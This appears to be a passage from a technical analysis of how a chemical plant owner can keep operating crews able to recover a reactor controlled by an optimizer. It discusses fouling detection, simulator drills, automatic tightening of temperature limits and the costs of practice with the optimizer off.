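Measurement error limits how early this method can detect fouling. Suppose each day's estimate has an independent random error of 3 percent. A monthly average then has an error of about 0.55 percent, and the difference between two monthly averages has an error of 0.77 percent. The owner might wait for a drop of 1.5 percent, about twice that error, before treating it as real. At 5 percent a year, a drop of that size takes 3.6 months, and the owner would detect it after about 4.6 months by comparing the first month's average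 with a later one. The margin at 288 °C is gone after 5.1 months, which leaves about two weeks to respond. Until there is enough data to rule it out, it is safer to assume that fouling is proceeding at the fastest plausible rate.

Operators can estimate catalyst activity from the temperature needed to keep the same reaction rate. This estimate can lead to the wrong diagnosis, as in Layton's example, where fouling was mistaken for deactivation. To find wear in a part that matters only in an emergency, like the slide valve at Superior, operators have to inspect or test that part.

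The plant's data historian records whether each controller was in automatic or manual mode, so an owner can count the hours that each operator spends controlling the plant by hand. The auditors found this figure missing in aviation. It is a weak measure of readiness, because an operator can control the plant by hand for 50 quiet hours without performing a recovery. The owner can also use shift rosters to count the people on duty who have completed a timed recovery in, say, the past three months. That count changes as soon as someone leaves, but it doesn't measure how well the remaining people work together.

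Before a new version of the model takes over, engineers can run the old and new versions under the same test conditions and compare the resulting setpoints, since a version number alone doesn't show how these differ. They also need to track where the plant actually runs, because even an unchanged model may move the plant to a different operating state when the feed or the weather changes.

Regulators already use some events to trigger investigations or retraining. The process-safety rule requires an employer to begin investigating an incident within 48 hours if it could have caused a catastrophic release. At nuclear plants, poor performance in an evaluation can put an operator into accelerated retraining.

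A more sensitive trigger catches more real problems but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. The gain from accepting more can be large. In Gan and Gan's simulation of error checking, people with the strongest automated checker found 21.5 percent of errors when the checker failed. Letting them wrongly reject 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raised this to 50.6 percent, with no increase in skill.

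For the example reactor, it would be reasonable to give each shift a drill at least every 2.5 months, and sooner if continuous estimates or events warrant it. Neither should be grounds for postponing a drill, because a steady heat-transfer coefficient provides no evidence about the crew's abilities.

### Tightening automatically and widening on evidence

A warning sign is usually ambiguous, and it may take weeks to find out what it means. The software therefore lowers the top of the permitted range as soon as a warning appears. The owner raises it again only after crews have shown that they can recover the plant in its current condition.

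Suppose the owner sets the top of the range equal to the calculated limit, and has decided in advance to assume 20 minutes for any shift that loses an experienced member. The cooling fouls by 5 percent a year:

| Month | Event | Slowest crew's time | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All shifts pass drills with clean cooling | 15 minutes | 291.0 °C |
| 2 | Fouling continues | 15 minutes | 289.8 °C |
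| 3 | An experienced operator leaves | 20 minutes (assumed) | 285.7 °C |
| 4 | The affected shift is timed in drills | 17 minutes | 287.1 °C |
| 6 | Fouling continues | 17 minutes | 285.8 °C |
| 6 | Maintenance cleans the cooling system, and all shifts pass new drills | 17 minutes | 289.8 °C |

An optimizer running the plant at 288 °C would have to lower the temperature in month 3. The table leaves out the reserve that a real owner would also subtract for errors in the estimates.

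The case for this rule rests on unequal costs. Suppose that tightening the range for a month costs $20,000 in lost production, a failed recovery costs $5 million, and the upset occurs once a year on average. If p is the probability that the crew would fail at the current setpoint, tightening pays when

p × $5 million / 12 > $20,000,

or when p is above 4.8 percent. This assumes that the tighter range removes the danger. A warning could then be false 19 times out of 20 and still be worth acting on. With a cheaper failure, such as a trip that stops production for a day, the owner should tolerate more risk before tightening.

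If each of five indicators gives one false warning a year, the rule will tighten the range five times a year without cause, and managers may start overriding it. Each override should therefore have a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. *Writing in the Margins* stresses that owners should guard against the normalization of deviance when they document limits, and a growing list of overrides would be an early sign of it.

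Moving away from one limit can bring the plant closer to another. In some reactors, a lower temperature lets unreacted feed build up, and that feed can react all at once when the temperature rises. The owner has to work out in advance which direction is safe for each upset and how fast the optimizer may move the plant that way. If two upsets require opposite moves, automatic tightening isn't suitable, and the warning should go to the crew and an engineer instead.

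New drills are required even after a cleaning, which gives the crew more time, because the crew may have become used to how the reactor responds with fouled cooling. One drill per shift is a small effort to get 4 °C back.

### Keeping the simulator as old as the plant

These drills are reliable only if the simulator matches the reactor's current cooling. If it still represents clean cooling, a crew starting from 288 °C has 20 minutes before the simulated reactor trips, so a crew that takes 16 minutes passes. On the real reactor with 5 percent of its cooling lost, the same crew would have 11 minutes, and the reactor would trip about 5 minutes before the crew finished.

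Nuclear rules partly address this problem. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a simulator to reproduce the reactor's most recent load of fuel if license applicants practice control maneuvers on it instead of on the reactor. Owners must test a simulator's performance throughout its life and correct the discrepancies they find. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators*, a draft guide open for comment until May 2026 endorses the 2018 edition of the industry's simulator standard for operating tests and retraining.

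The owner of a chemical plant can enter the latest estimates of heat transfer and catalyst activity into the simulator before each round of drills. The drill should begin in the state in which the current optimizer would hand over the plant, even if the cooling valve would already be 90 percent open. Engineers can then replay a recent disturbance and compare the simulated temperatures with the recorded ones. If they are unsure how fouled the cooling system is, the drill should use the worst plausible value. If fouling caused a loss of 7 percent instead of 5, the crew would have 9.5 minutes.

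This takes engineering time and requires a simulator. Without one, crews could only walk through the recovery steps at the real equipment without operating it, so the plant's owner would need a larger margin.

### What practice with the optimizer off costs

Crews also need some experience of controlling the real plant. Suppose the optimizer earns $2 million a year more than the conventional controls, or about $228 an hour, and four crews share the work:

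| Practice on the running plant | Hours off a year | Lost earnings a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week every quarter | 672 | $153,000 |
| One hour in every 12-hour shift | 730 | $167,000 |
| One 12-hour shift per crew every quarter | 192 | $44,000 |

Strobhar's suggestion in Chemical Processing, an hour in each shift, would therefore cost slightly more than the weekly shutdowns it would replace. But operators would practice every time they come to work, instead of going up to 12 weeks without practice. The owner could reduce the cost by choosing hours when the optimizer gains least, such as when product prices are low.

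All three options give practice in steady running, since nobody should cause a dangerous upset on purpose. They are safer at a cooler setpoint. At 280 °C with clean cooling and fresh catalyst, a crew that met a real upset during practice would have 33 minutes to respond.

Simulator drills are cheaper and more like an actual recovery. Five two-hour sessions a year for four crews of four people take 160 hours of staff time, or $16,000 at $100 an hour, plus the cost of keeping the simulator current. Strobhar's center also planned to test short lessons sent to operators during their shifts, and displays designed for operators instead of engineers, to see which gave the most improvement for its cost.

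If the upset occurs once a year and a failed recovery costs $5 million, the quarterly shift of practice has to lower the chance of failure by 0.9 percentage points to pay for itself, and a week off every quarter has to lower it by 3.1 points. Nobody has measured such an effect at a plant, so an owner would have to time the crews before and after a trial period.

The burden also depends on how many upsets need this treatment. NUREG-0711 recommends matching the amount of monitoring to the safety importance of each action. Frequent drills are worthwhile mainly for serious upsets that leave the crew tens of minutes to respond.

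### What a few drills can show

A shift that drills every 2.5 months completes about five drills a year, far fewer than the 59 successes needed to demonstrate a 95 percent success rate. But a recheck has an easier job than the original demonstration, because it only has to reveal that the crew has become much worse. If a shift's true success rate had fallen to 50 percent, the chance of at least one failure in five drills would be

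1 − 0.5^5 = 97 percent.

A shift that still succeeded 95 percent of the time would fail at least one drill in about 23 percent of years, so a single failure doesn't prove that the shift has declined. It is still reason to tighten the range and test again. Under the NRC's guide, owners should also find out whether the failure is isolated or has a cause that could affect other crews, such as a confusing display.

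Drill times are more informative than pass/fail results. If a shift's times vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the average of five drills has an error of about 0.7 minutes, and the difference between two years' averages has an error of about 0.9 minutes. A slowdown of 2 minutes would therefore probably stand out. A half-minute slowdown would be too small to notice, but it would lower the limit by only 0.3 °C with clean cooling.
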